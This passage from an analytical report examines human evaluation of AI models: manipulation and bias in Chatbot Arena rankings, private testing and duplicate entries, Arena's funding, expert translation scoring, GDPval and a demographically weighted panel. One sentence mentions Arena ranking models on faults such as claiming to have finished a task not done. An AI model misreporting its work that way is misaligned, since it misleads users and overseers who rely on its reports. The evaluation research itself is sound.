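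Rising standards can also shrink the gaps in the ranking without changing its order. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model gets two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 70% of votes have a winner, it leads by about 83 points. If only 56% do, its lead falls to about 66 points, although voters are just as good at telling the two models apart.

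Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms keep some unchanged models in circulation. When they used the trend in other models' battles to correct the verdicts on a given model, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Auditors could borrow this idea. Coders who grade answers one at a time make absolute judgements, and their standards may rise too, even with a codebook. An auditor who repeats a study could mix some answers from the previous round into the new sample and see whether coders now mark them more harshly. If the BBC's journalists became stricter between their two rounds, for example, the published figures understate the assistants' improvement.

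## What an open arena leaves uncontrolled

An auditor can mix old answers into a new sample because the auditor chooses both the answers and the coders. In an arena, anonymous visitors, the platform and the competing companies share these decisions. A ranking therefore depends on who votes, which models are compared, which versions companies enter, which results become public and, possibly, who pays for the platform.

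### Careless and hostile voters

Some visitors may vote without reading, and others may want a particular model to win. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much such votes could change the ranking. They treated the ranking from about 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models as correct, then recalculated it as if 10% of the votes had been random, or had all gone to one chosen model.

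| Model | Original place | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

The paper's abstract reports an effect of up to five places, but that figure applies only to the random votes. Hostile votes raised Llama-2-13B by 11 places.

The random votes probably did less harm than the table suggests. Like honest mistakes, they narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them, so a lead of 70 points shrinks to about 63. The two five-place moves went in opposite directions, and with 5% random votes Llama-2-13B had dropped two places instead of rising, so chance is a likely explanation for both. A typical model in this data set had about 1,800 battles, so its score has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, which can span several places where the ranking is crowded.

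Hostile votes are more serious because they all push the same way. If a manipulator casts a tenth of the votes in one model's battles, all for that model, a model that would have won half of them wins 55%, which raises its rating by about 35 points. For a model with 20,000 votes, this would take about 2,000 hostile votes.

Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real visitors vote carelessly, and such votes are hard to find afterwards. The team gave four computer science undergraduates clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' chance-corrected agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Four students are a small group, but if careful raters agree so little, an unusual vote is poor evidence of carelessness. A platform is more likely to spot careless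 voters by comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Changing a few votes can alter the ranking if they are the right ones. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for those with the most influence on the ranking. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, put a different model in first place. Reversing a single vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place.

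These figures mainly show how close the contests were. The researchers could see every vote and change any of them, which no visitor can do. Thirty random changes barely affected the ranking, and even 30 carefully chosen reversals swapped the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Close contests are fragile in sport too, where the same search found that reversing 15 of 109,892 NBA basketball results would have changed the top-rated team.

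The 23rd model needed 12 reversed votes to overtake the 22nd by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across the study's seven data sets, changes of this kind took about 13 times as many votes as simply swapping two models' order. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as equal therefore avoid the most fragile results, though 12 votes is still very few.

In a more realistic test, the manipulator couldn't choose which models met in each battle. Moving a model above or below a chosen rank then took about 74 votes on average across the data sets. Arena's text ranking now has millions of votes, so it would take more votes to move a model there, especially one that isn't nearly tied with another.

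### Defences against manipulation

In its policy of May that year, LMArena (2025) listed its main defences. It checked for automated visitors, limited the daily votes from each internet address, looked for malicious voting patterns and delayed updates so that staff could deal with problems. Several of these checks were already running in October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues had a program submit 100 prompts to the live site and vote on the answers. The checks didn't stop it. (The program voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.)

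*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers two other kinds of manipulation: writing prompts that suit a particular model, and entering additional models whose presence helps it. It concludes that manipulation is feasible on Arena's smaller rankings, which have around 100,000 votes. Manipulating the text ranking, which had more than five million votes at the time, would take more effort, but the difficulty does not grow exponentially with the number of votes. Suggested defences include blocking visitors who write prompts without voting and grouping similar prompts so that large numbers of them count for less.

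Another approach is to assume that some bad votes will get through. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) presents a method for calculating how much rigging a claim such as "model A is better than model B" can tolerate, and applies it to 1.8 million Arena votes. Arena could publish these tolerances with its scores to show readers which leads a small group of cheats could have produced.

### Which models meet

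The platform decides which models meet, and how often. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these decisions, and the platform's rules on private testing, had favoured a few large companies. Their data covered two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

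Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explained that the platform shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, which is a reasonable aim for a site that relies on volunteers. Models that appear in fewer battles get less precise Bradley–Terry scores, though unequal numbers of battles don't by themselves bias the scores.

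The arena also gives some companies more data than others. A company that runs its own model for the arena receives every prompt the site sends to it, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

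LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total and that the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides disagreed about whether open-weight models count as open, but they nearly agreed on the numbers, since the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%.

### Models that quietly disappeared

The platform also decides when a model stops competing. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. About 88% of open-weight models had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This gap is much smaller than the one in data shares.

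A retired model keeps its score but faces no new questions. If visitors later ask more about programming, a retired model that was good at it gets no credit, and its old results still affect the scores of its former opponents. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied between two kinds of task. Retiring one halfway through, as the tasks were changing, altered the final ranking. They chose the win rates, so the simulation shows only that this can happen.

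Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, along with all of its battles, from the 57,477 Arena votes. Twenty-eight models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Deleting a model's past battles is more drastic than retiring the model and keeping them, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on which models it includes.

LMArena accepted the complaint about transparency. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and its policy set 15 June 2025 as the start of a public list.

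### Private versions

Singh and colleagues wanted to know how many models companies were testing under code names before release. Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,800 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more in the arena for models that interpret images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

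Models sometimes give wrong answers about their origins, so the counts are approximate. The period also happened to cover the run-up to a major Meta release. But LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply.

LMArena disputed the claim that privately testing several versions was an "unstated policy" for a chosen few. LMSYS had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and LMArena maintained that any company could enter as many versions as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though some of Cohere's were part of the study. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everybody could test several versions, which implies that the old policy had not made this clear. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but smaller developers may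 not have realised that they could enter several versions.

### Picking the best score

Private testing can raise a company's score even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten versions with a true score of 1300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so a company that publishes only its highest score can expect about 1315, a gain of 15 points from luck. In the recent Arena ranking described earlier, 15 points separated first place from third.

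A standard error of 10 points is about what a model has after 1,000 votes. After 3,000 votes it is closer to six.

| Equally good versions | Average excess of the best score after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 13 points |

Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 13 points in the table, so LMArena was roughly right about the size of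 luck's effect.

It was also right that the effect fades. Suppose the company chooses its best version after 1,000 votes, when its score is 15 points too high, and the version then collects 3,000 new votes. The expected excess falls to about four points if the platform combines old and new votes, and to zero if it counts only the new ones.

However, versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 34 points above the average version. About seven of those points are luck, and the rest will remain however many new votes are collected. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, argues that the lasting part is not a problem because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if the aim is to please arena voters. But a company with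 27 attempts has an advantage over an equally capable company with one, and readers of the ranking can't see how many attempts each company made.

The critics also tested this on the real arena by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the platform. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is well within chance. But the critics' point was that chance can move a model several places, which benefits a company that is allowed to withdraw the lower score.

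### Training on arena data

Arena prompts are useful to developers partly because prompts recur, so one month's prompts give some idea of the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that the arena had sent to Cohere's models. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

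To see how much arena data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from the arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
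|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. The researchers saw this as evidence that companies can train for the arena without making their models better overall. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the arena.

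This objection is sound. A rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 arena points, and nobody has shown that the training would produce anything like this with human voters. Singh and colleagues relied on ArenaHard ranking models in almost the same order as the arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation was measured across existing models and may not hold for a model trained on prompts very similar to the test's. A knowledge test is also a narrow check on whether the model improved in other ways, since arena data might well help it write a better email. The experiment shows that arena data helps a model on a test built from arena prompts, which makes the unequal shares of that data a real concern, but it doesn't show how much they affected the ranking.

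### Llama 4 Maverick

A company could also enter a different model from the one it released to the public, as Meta did with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had customised its entry, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta had not interpreted the arena's policy the way the platform expected companies to, and should have made the customisation clearer. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the public version to the arena and announced stricter rules.

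The votes for the experimental version may all have been genuine, in which case defences against hostile voters would not have helped. The score was no guide to the quality of the model that people could download. The adjustment for tone and emojis described earlier lowered this version's score, which suggests that voters liked it partly for its style.

An audit can have the same problem if the company gives the auditors a special version to test. The EBU avoided this by testing the free public assistants.

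### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The right-hand column gives the rules in Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives the results of private tests only to the company |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as capacity allows |
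| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena did more to address luck and mismatched versions. Under its May 2025 policy, it marked a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and the label stayed until the public model had collected 2,000 new votes. The later rule covers every anonymously tested model, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are "enough" or whether Arena then discards the old ones. Discarding them would remove the effect of luck completely.

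The rules on early access address the Maverick problem more directly. A company that wants a score before a model's official launch must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can be evaluated again. Arena can enforce this only if somebody notices the difference, but a company can no longer claim to have misunderstood what Arena expects.

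Arena still allows private testing. Its policy allows up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model, so companies can learn a great deal from visitors before the public sees a score.

### Entering the same model twice

A ban on private testing would not fully solve the problem, because a company can also enter near-copies of a model publicly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assuming that every entry was public and every vote was honest. They also assumed that the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, which favours the arena.

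Entering a copy of a model gives the company another chance of a lucky score. It also adds battles, which can move other models' scores up or down. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, the benefit of the extra try outweighs the effect of the added battles for any model with a real but uncertain chance of coming first in a ranking that matters to its maker.

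A simulation generated new votes by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. In the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one additional copy could raise a model by about eight places. The benefit was much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. It also mostly disappeared for models at the very top, where scores are further apart than in the middle and there are few places left to gain.

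Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company must rank its own models in advance. The arena calculates scores as usual, then gives each model the lowest of its own score and the scores of all the models its company ranked above it.

Suppose a company enters two copies with a true strength of 1300, and each is equally likely to score 1290 or 1310. At least one copy scores 1310 in three cases out of four, so the company's best score averages 1305. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the company must name one copy as its first choice. If that copy scores 1290 and the other 1310, the arena lowers the second score to 1290. The company's best score is then always its first choice's score, which averages 1300, so entering a second copy gives it no advantage.

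The arena's operators don't need to know which models are copies. This is a great advantage, because companies can disguise copies with small changes and the operators usually can't inspect a proprietary model. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a company can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever order the company submits. In the simulations, copies brought almost no benefit.

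If companies rank their models correctly, the method also can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it ranked models more accurately than the current method did, even when the companies' orders were moderately wrong. It lost this advantage only when the companies made very many mistakes.

But a company may have a reason to submit the wrong order. Suppose its proprietary model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of coming first in its category. If the company ranks the proprietary model higher, an unlucky score for that model could also lower the open-weight model's score. The company might therefore put the weaker model first. Hays and colleagues suggest making the correction separately within each category, which removes this incentive but could put the same two models in a different order in different rankings.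 Another version ignores the company's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

The proof also assumes that companies enter all their models at once. In a live arena, a company could add copies one at a time and rank each new one first until it got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters because companies keep adding new models to Arena. Arena's policy does not call for companies to rank their own models. Even without a complete proof for live rankings, the method would make copying less attractive, particularly in the small categories where copying helps most.

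### Who pays

The group behind the arena formed a company in April 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the founders had not yet settled on a business model, but expected AI companies to want "neutral and reliable evaluation services". The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*).

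Arena earns part of its income from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The chief executive acknowledged that this income depended on how much customers used the service and was not recurring. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

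When Arena announced that funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use. It also published a preliminary ranking of how well models stick to what users want, which covers faults such as a model claiming to have finished a task it has not done. Several OpenAI models were near the top, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. A poor result in such a ranking could embarrass a developer more than losing a few places for style, so a developer that is a paying customer would have more reason to object.

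The arrangement doesn't show that anyone has bought a higher ranking. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the paid service existed, so their findings can't show whether payment affects rankings. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its reputation, which is partly why customers pay for its analyses. The more realistic worry is that Arena, whose income depends on use, has a reason to set rules that give developers plenty of the private tests and conversation data they want. A strict limit on private versions would be fairer to small competitors, but Arena might lose business.

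Arena's stated safeguards apply to all companies. Once it starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. It corrects scores for unequal numbers of battles, and its scoring code is open. But the ranking policy has no rules about paying customers. For example, it doesn't require Arena to separate the staff who sell evaluations from those who run the ranking, or to publish a list of clients.

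Open code is only a partial check while Arena withholds most of the votes. In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public ranking from that July, with the names of the models. Full records would show how often each customer's models had appeared, but not what happened in private tests.

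## What changes when professionals or sampled panels judge

An organiser who distrusts anonymous votes can instead recruit professionals who can spot errors, or a panel whose members resemble the public. Chatbot Arena's 2024 check against experts covered only 160 battles, and Surge AI didn't say who reread its 500 votes, so neither shows clearly what better judges change. Machine translation offers a more direct test, because professional translators have judged thousands of outputs from systems that cheaper raters had already scored.

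### Translators re-mark a competition

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people score translations from rival systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, taken from the 2020 test. Five of the 20 sets came from human translators. The English-to-German test had 1,418 segments of news text, each a sentence or a little more, and the Chinese-to-English test had 2,000. Six professionals worked on each language pair. For each segment, three of the six marked all ten translations without knowing who or what had produced them.

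They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from two EU research projects for classifying translation errors. The translator highlights each error, picks a category and rates its severity.

| Category | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, wrong level of formality |
| Terminology | A term that is wrong for the context or used inconsistently |
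| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for names, dates or currencies |
| Non-translation | Text too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors |

A translation loses 5 points for each major error, which may mislead the reader, and 1 point for each minor error, which a reader would notice without being misled. A minor punctuation error loses only 0.1 points, while a non-translation loses 25. The translators could also record a personal preference, which led to no deduction.

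Suppose a system translates a sentence meaning "The minister rejected the plan on Tuesday" as "The minister accepted the plan on tuesday ." The wrong verb is a major mistranslation (5 points), the missing capital is a minor spelling error (1) and the space before the full stop is a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If two translators give 6.1 and a third overlooks the missing capital and gives 5.1, the segment's score is the average, about 5.8. A system's score is the average over all its segments, and lower is better.

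Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and kept their order stable. Major errors alone put the systems in almost the same order as the full score, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the exact weight.

### Better judges or a better procedure?

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, which WMT's raters had not done. In English to German, WMT's raters had placed two machine systems above one of the human translations and all seven machine systems above another. In Chinese to English, the only human translation they scored came last of nine.

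Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between WMT's scores and the MQM scores as low for German and negative for Chinese. They also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from a separate group of professionals, which helps to show why. Their published rankings make it possible to count how many pairs of systems each method put in the same order as MQM:

| Raters and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
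|---|---|---|
| WMT's own ratings | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Getting 18 of 36 pairs right is no better than random ordering. Much of the disagreement, though, was about the human translations. Among the machine systems alone, WMT's ratings matched MQM on about two-thirds of the pairs in both languages.

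Professionals using only a seven-point scale ranked the systems in almost exactly the same order as MQM. For ranking, hiring professionals mattered more than giving them a detailed error scheme. Amateur raters were only part of the problem, however. WMT's procedure was probably at fault for German, since the crowd workers did well on that language and WMT's own raters had been a mixture of researchers and translators. WMT collected about one rating for every two segments, compared with three per segment from the professionals, and rated different documents for different systems. For Chinese, WMT's crowd workers compared the English output with a human translation, without using the Chinese source.

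Professional judgement greatly changed the size of the gaps. On the 0 to 6 scale, crowd workers put the best human German translation 0.20 points ahead of the best machine system, while professionals put it 1.21 points ahead. Under MQM, the machine systems averaged 2.9 times as many error points as ordinary human translations into German, and 1.5 times as many into English.

The error marks also show why systems scored as they did. Among the machine systems, the Japanese entry Tohoku was the most accurate in German but ordinary in fluency, while eTranslation was the most fluent but less accurate. Human translators did worse than machines in one respect, adding information that was not in the original. Developers can use findings like these, which they could not get from votes, however many they collected.

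### How far to trust the translators

Freitag and colleagues call their MQM scores a "platinum standard" but published no alpha or kappa for them. They compared the average score each translator gave, which is a fair test of strictness because the workloads were similar. In German, the averages ranged from 15% below the overall average for the most lenient translator to 23% above it for the strictest, and in English from 29% below to 26% above. Two translators with the same average could still have marked entirely different errors. One German translator, for example, often used the category for awkward style, while another hardly ever did.

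The separate group of professionals is more reassuring, because it arrived at nearly the same ranking using a different method. However, the two groups' scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5. Professional judgements therefore seem reliable for ranking these systems but much less reliable for judging a particular sentence.

An organiser would need about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese to reproduce the full ranking with an expected correlation of 0.9. Spreading the ratings over many documents helps, as does using the same sentences, and if possible the same raters, for every system. MQM guidelines give a cost of roughly a dollar per segment for three annotators, or about $34,000 for this study's 34,180 translated segments. In 2026, *Beyond Prompts* reported a cost of nearly $5 per segment for a single professional pass. At that rate, three passes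 over the same segments would cost about $500,000.

The organiser pays for evidence about accuracy from people able to judge it, using the same material for every system. Like an arena, the method has difficulty separating close competitors. It also lacks an arena's stream of new requests, since somebody has to choose the documents.

### What WMT does now

The 2021 results no longer describe current machine translation or WMT's current methods. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google Translate's entries in a WMT contest for automated scoring, between 2015 and 2023 WMT relied mostly on non-expert raters, who scored translations from 0 to 100. MQM data has existed since 2020, but for only seven language pairs. In 2024 WMT introduced error span annotation, which combines elements of 0-to-100 scoring and MQM.

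An annotator working this way highlights the errors and marks each as major or minor, without choosing a category, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. In the invented sentence about the minister, the annotator might highlight "accepted" as major and "tuesday" as minor, then give 40. Leaving out the categories makes this cheaper than MQM, but nobody can later count omissions separately from mistranslations. Unlike a quick overall rating, this method still requires the annotator to find the errors before choosing a score.

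The saving allows much wider coverage. The error span data from the 2025 competition covers 14 language pairs and five domains, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) first gave an automatic ranking so that participants could write up their work. It warned that this ranking might favour systems that use automatic metrics to select their own output, and said that the human ranking would replace it because human evaluation is more reliable.

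For 2026, WMT appears to have adopted the side-by-side comparison used in arenas. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper about a tool for evaluating translations, lists the competition's forthcoming report under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". *Contrastive ESA* (2026) adapts error span annotation so that an annotator judges several translations at once. This would combine the annotators' explicit marks with side-by-side comparison.

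Expert annotations no longer separate the leading systems as clearly as they did in 2021. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's error span annotations with a second set made by the same method and a third made under a new scheme called RATE. The human reference had the best weighted error count in WMT's annotations (0.99), Claude 3.5 had the best in the second set (7.56), and a system called Dubformer had the best under RATE (8.21). Annotators in the second and third sets evidently marked far more errors. The paper also finds that machine systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy, their weakest quality in 2021.

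### Professionals compare finished work

Translators can mark errors because they have a source text to check against. Much professional work has no such reference, since two lawyers can draft different letters for the same client and both letters can be good. OpenAI's *GDPval* therefore uses paired comparisons, as the arena does, but has people who work in the relevant occupation judge them.

The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work, and a task typically takes an expert about seven hours. Most come with reference files, and the finished work may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released, graders from the same occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained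 their choices in writing. One piece was by a human expert, which gives the results a fixed reference point that Arena scores lack. If a model wins half its comparisons with the expert, the graders consider its work about as good as an experienced professional's.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper, with work judged at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI ran this test and a competitor's model won it, which is some evidence against favouritism.

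Two graders agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI counted a win against a tie as half an agreement and did not correct for chance. If two graders each preferred the model's work in 40% of cases and never called a tie, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and 71% agreement would be about 0.40 after correcting for chance. OpenAI argues that kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the grades are ordered (loss, tie, win). This is a weak reason because alpha also works with ordered grades. Two experienced people can value different things in a business plan, so disagreement need not mean that the graders were careless. But a single professional's verdict does not firmly establish the quality of a piece of work.

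Appearance influenced these judges too. Claude did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, partly by viewing pages as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points. This is less worrying than an arena voter's liking for bold type, because a client would also object to a garbled slide. But the win rate still combines appearance and accuracy, as an arena vote does.

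Hiding the models' names did not fully conceal their identities. OpenAI noticed that its own models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

As an addition to the study, OpenAI asked other professionals to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and place it in one of four categories. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. They rated it bad or worse in about 29% of cases, including about 3% where they rated it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new grader thought the model's work was better than the human's. An employer can learn much more from this small piece of human coding than from the losses alone, because a 3% risk of catastrophe among the losing pieces could outweigh a good win rate in the paired comparison.

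Grading this way takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour each, that is almost 2,000 hours, or over $90,000 at the median wages OpenAI used in its cost estimates. The graders were more experienced than the median worker, so the actual cost was probably higher.

### From professional graders to model judges

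OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported these shares of wins or ties against human work in April:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The rise from 47.6% in about seven months is very large, but the measure counts a tie the same as a win, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. The table also doesn't show who did the grading, which matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time in the 2025 study.

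By July, OpenAI had switched to GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports chess-style scores of about 1748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1760 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the first version of GDPval-AA, a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the work, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies a "judge panel". OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, which introduced a later model, includes neither version in its results tables. The 2025 study tested older models, but it therefore remains the clearest evidence of what professionals themselves think of AI work.

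### A panel that resembles the public

Professionals can judge whether a contract is sound, but they are a poor guide to what the public wants from a chatbot. Arena visitors are also an unreliable guide because they choose to take part and the platform knows little about them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to fix this with HUMAINE, an arena whose voters they recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. All three worked for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so they had a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

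The study tested 28 models with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. They then answered five questions by choosing one model or a tie. Four questions covered task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. In the fifth, participants chose an overall winner. A language model checked for low-effort messages and warned the people who wrote them. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings and had to leave.

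Petrova and colleagues then fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model. Model A's advantage over model B for a particular participant is:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

θ is a model's general strength. u is the sum of three adjustments to that strength, one each for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. Dividing by √3 stops the three together from counting for more than a single one would. The larger η is, the more likely the participant is to choose A. Finally, the researchers weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data.

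The weighting can change which model ranks higher even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If 70% of an arena's visitors are under 35, A wins 55.5% of battles. If the weights reduce their share to 30%, A wins 49.5% and drops behind B.

### How groups and qualities changed the ranking

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order of the other models depended on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth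 in the older one.

Some of this movement is due to chance, because each group supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, about five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of models, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally, because their samples were similar in size. Even if it explained the entire shift of 1.3 to 1.5 ranks between ethnic groups and between political groups, age would still have made a real difference.

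The reason is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked about different things. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users may have different ideas of what AI should do. They would have to give every age group the same prompts to tell whether the difference comes from tastes or topics.

The ranking also changed with the question. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on communication style and conversational flow. Magistral was second on flow, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. (The paper is inconsistent about first place. One passage puts Gemini first on all five questions, but another puts DeepSeek's model first on communication style.) Someone choosing an assistant for legal research and someone who wants a pleasant conversation could use the same data to make different choices, which a single vote does not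 allow.

The question about trust, ethics and safety often failed to separate the models. Participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but a chat about football or dinner gives people little to judge by. Most people would also miss an error stated confidently. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with specially designed scenarios, which would make the study more like an audit.

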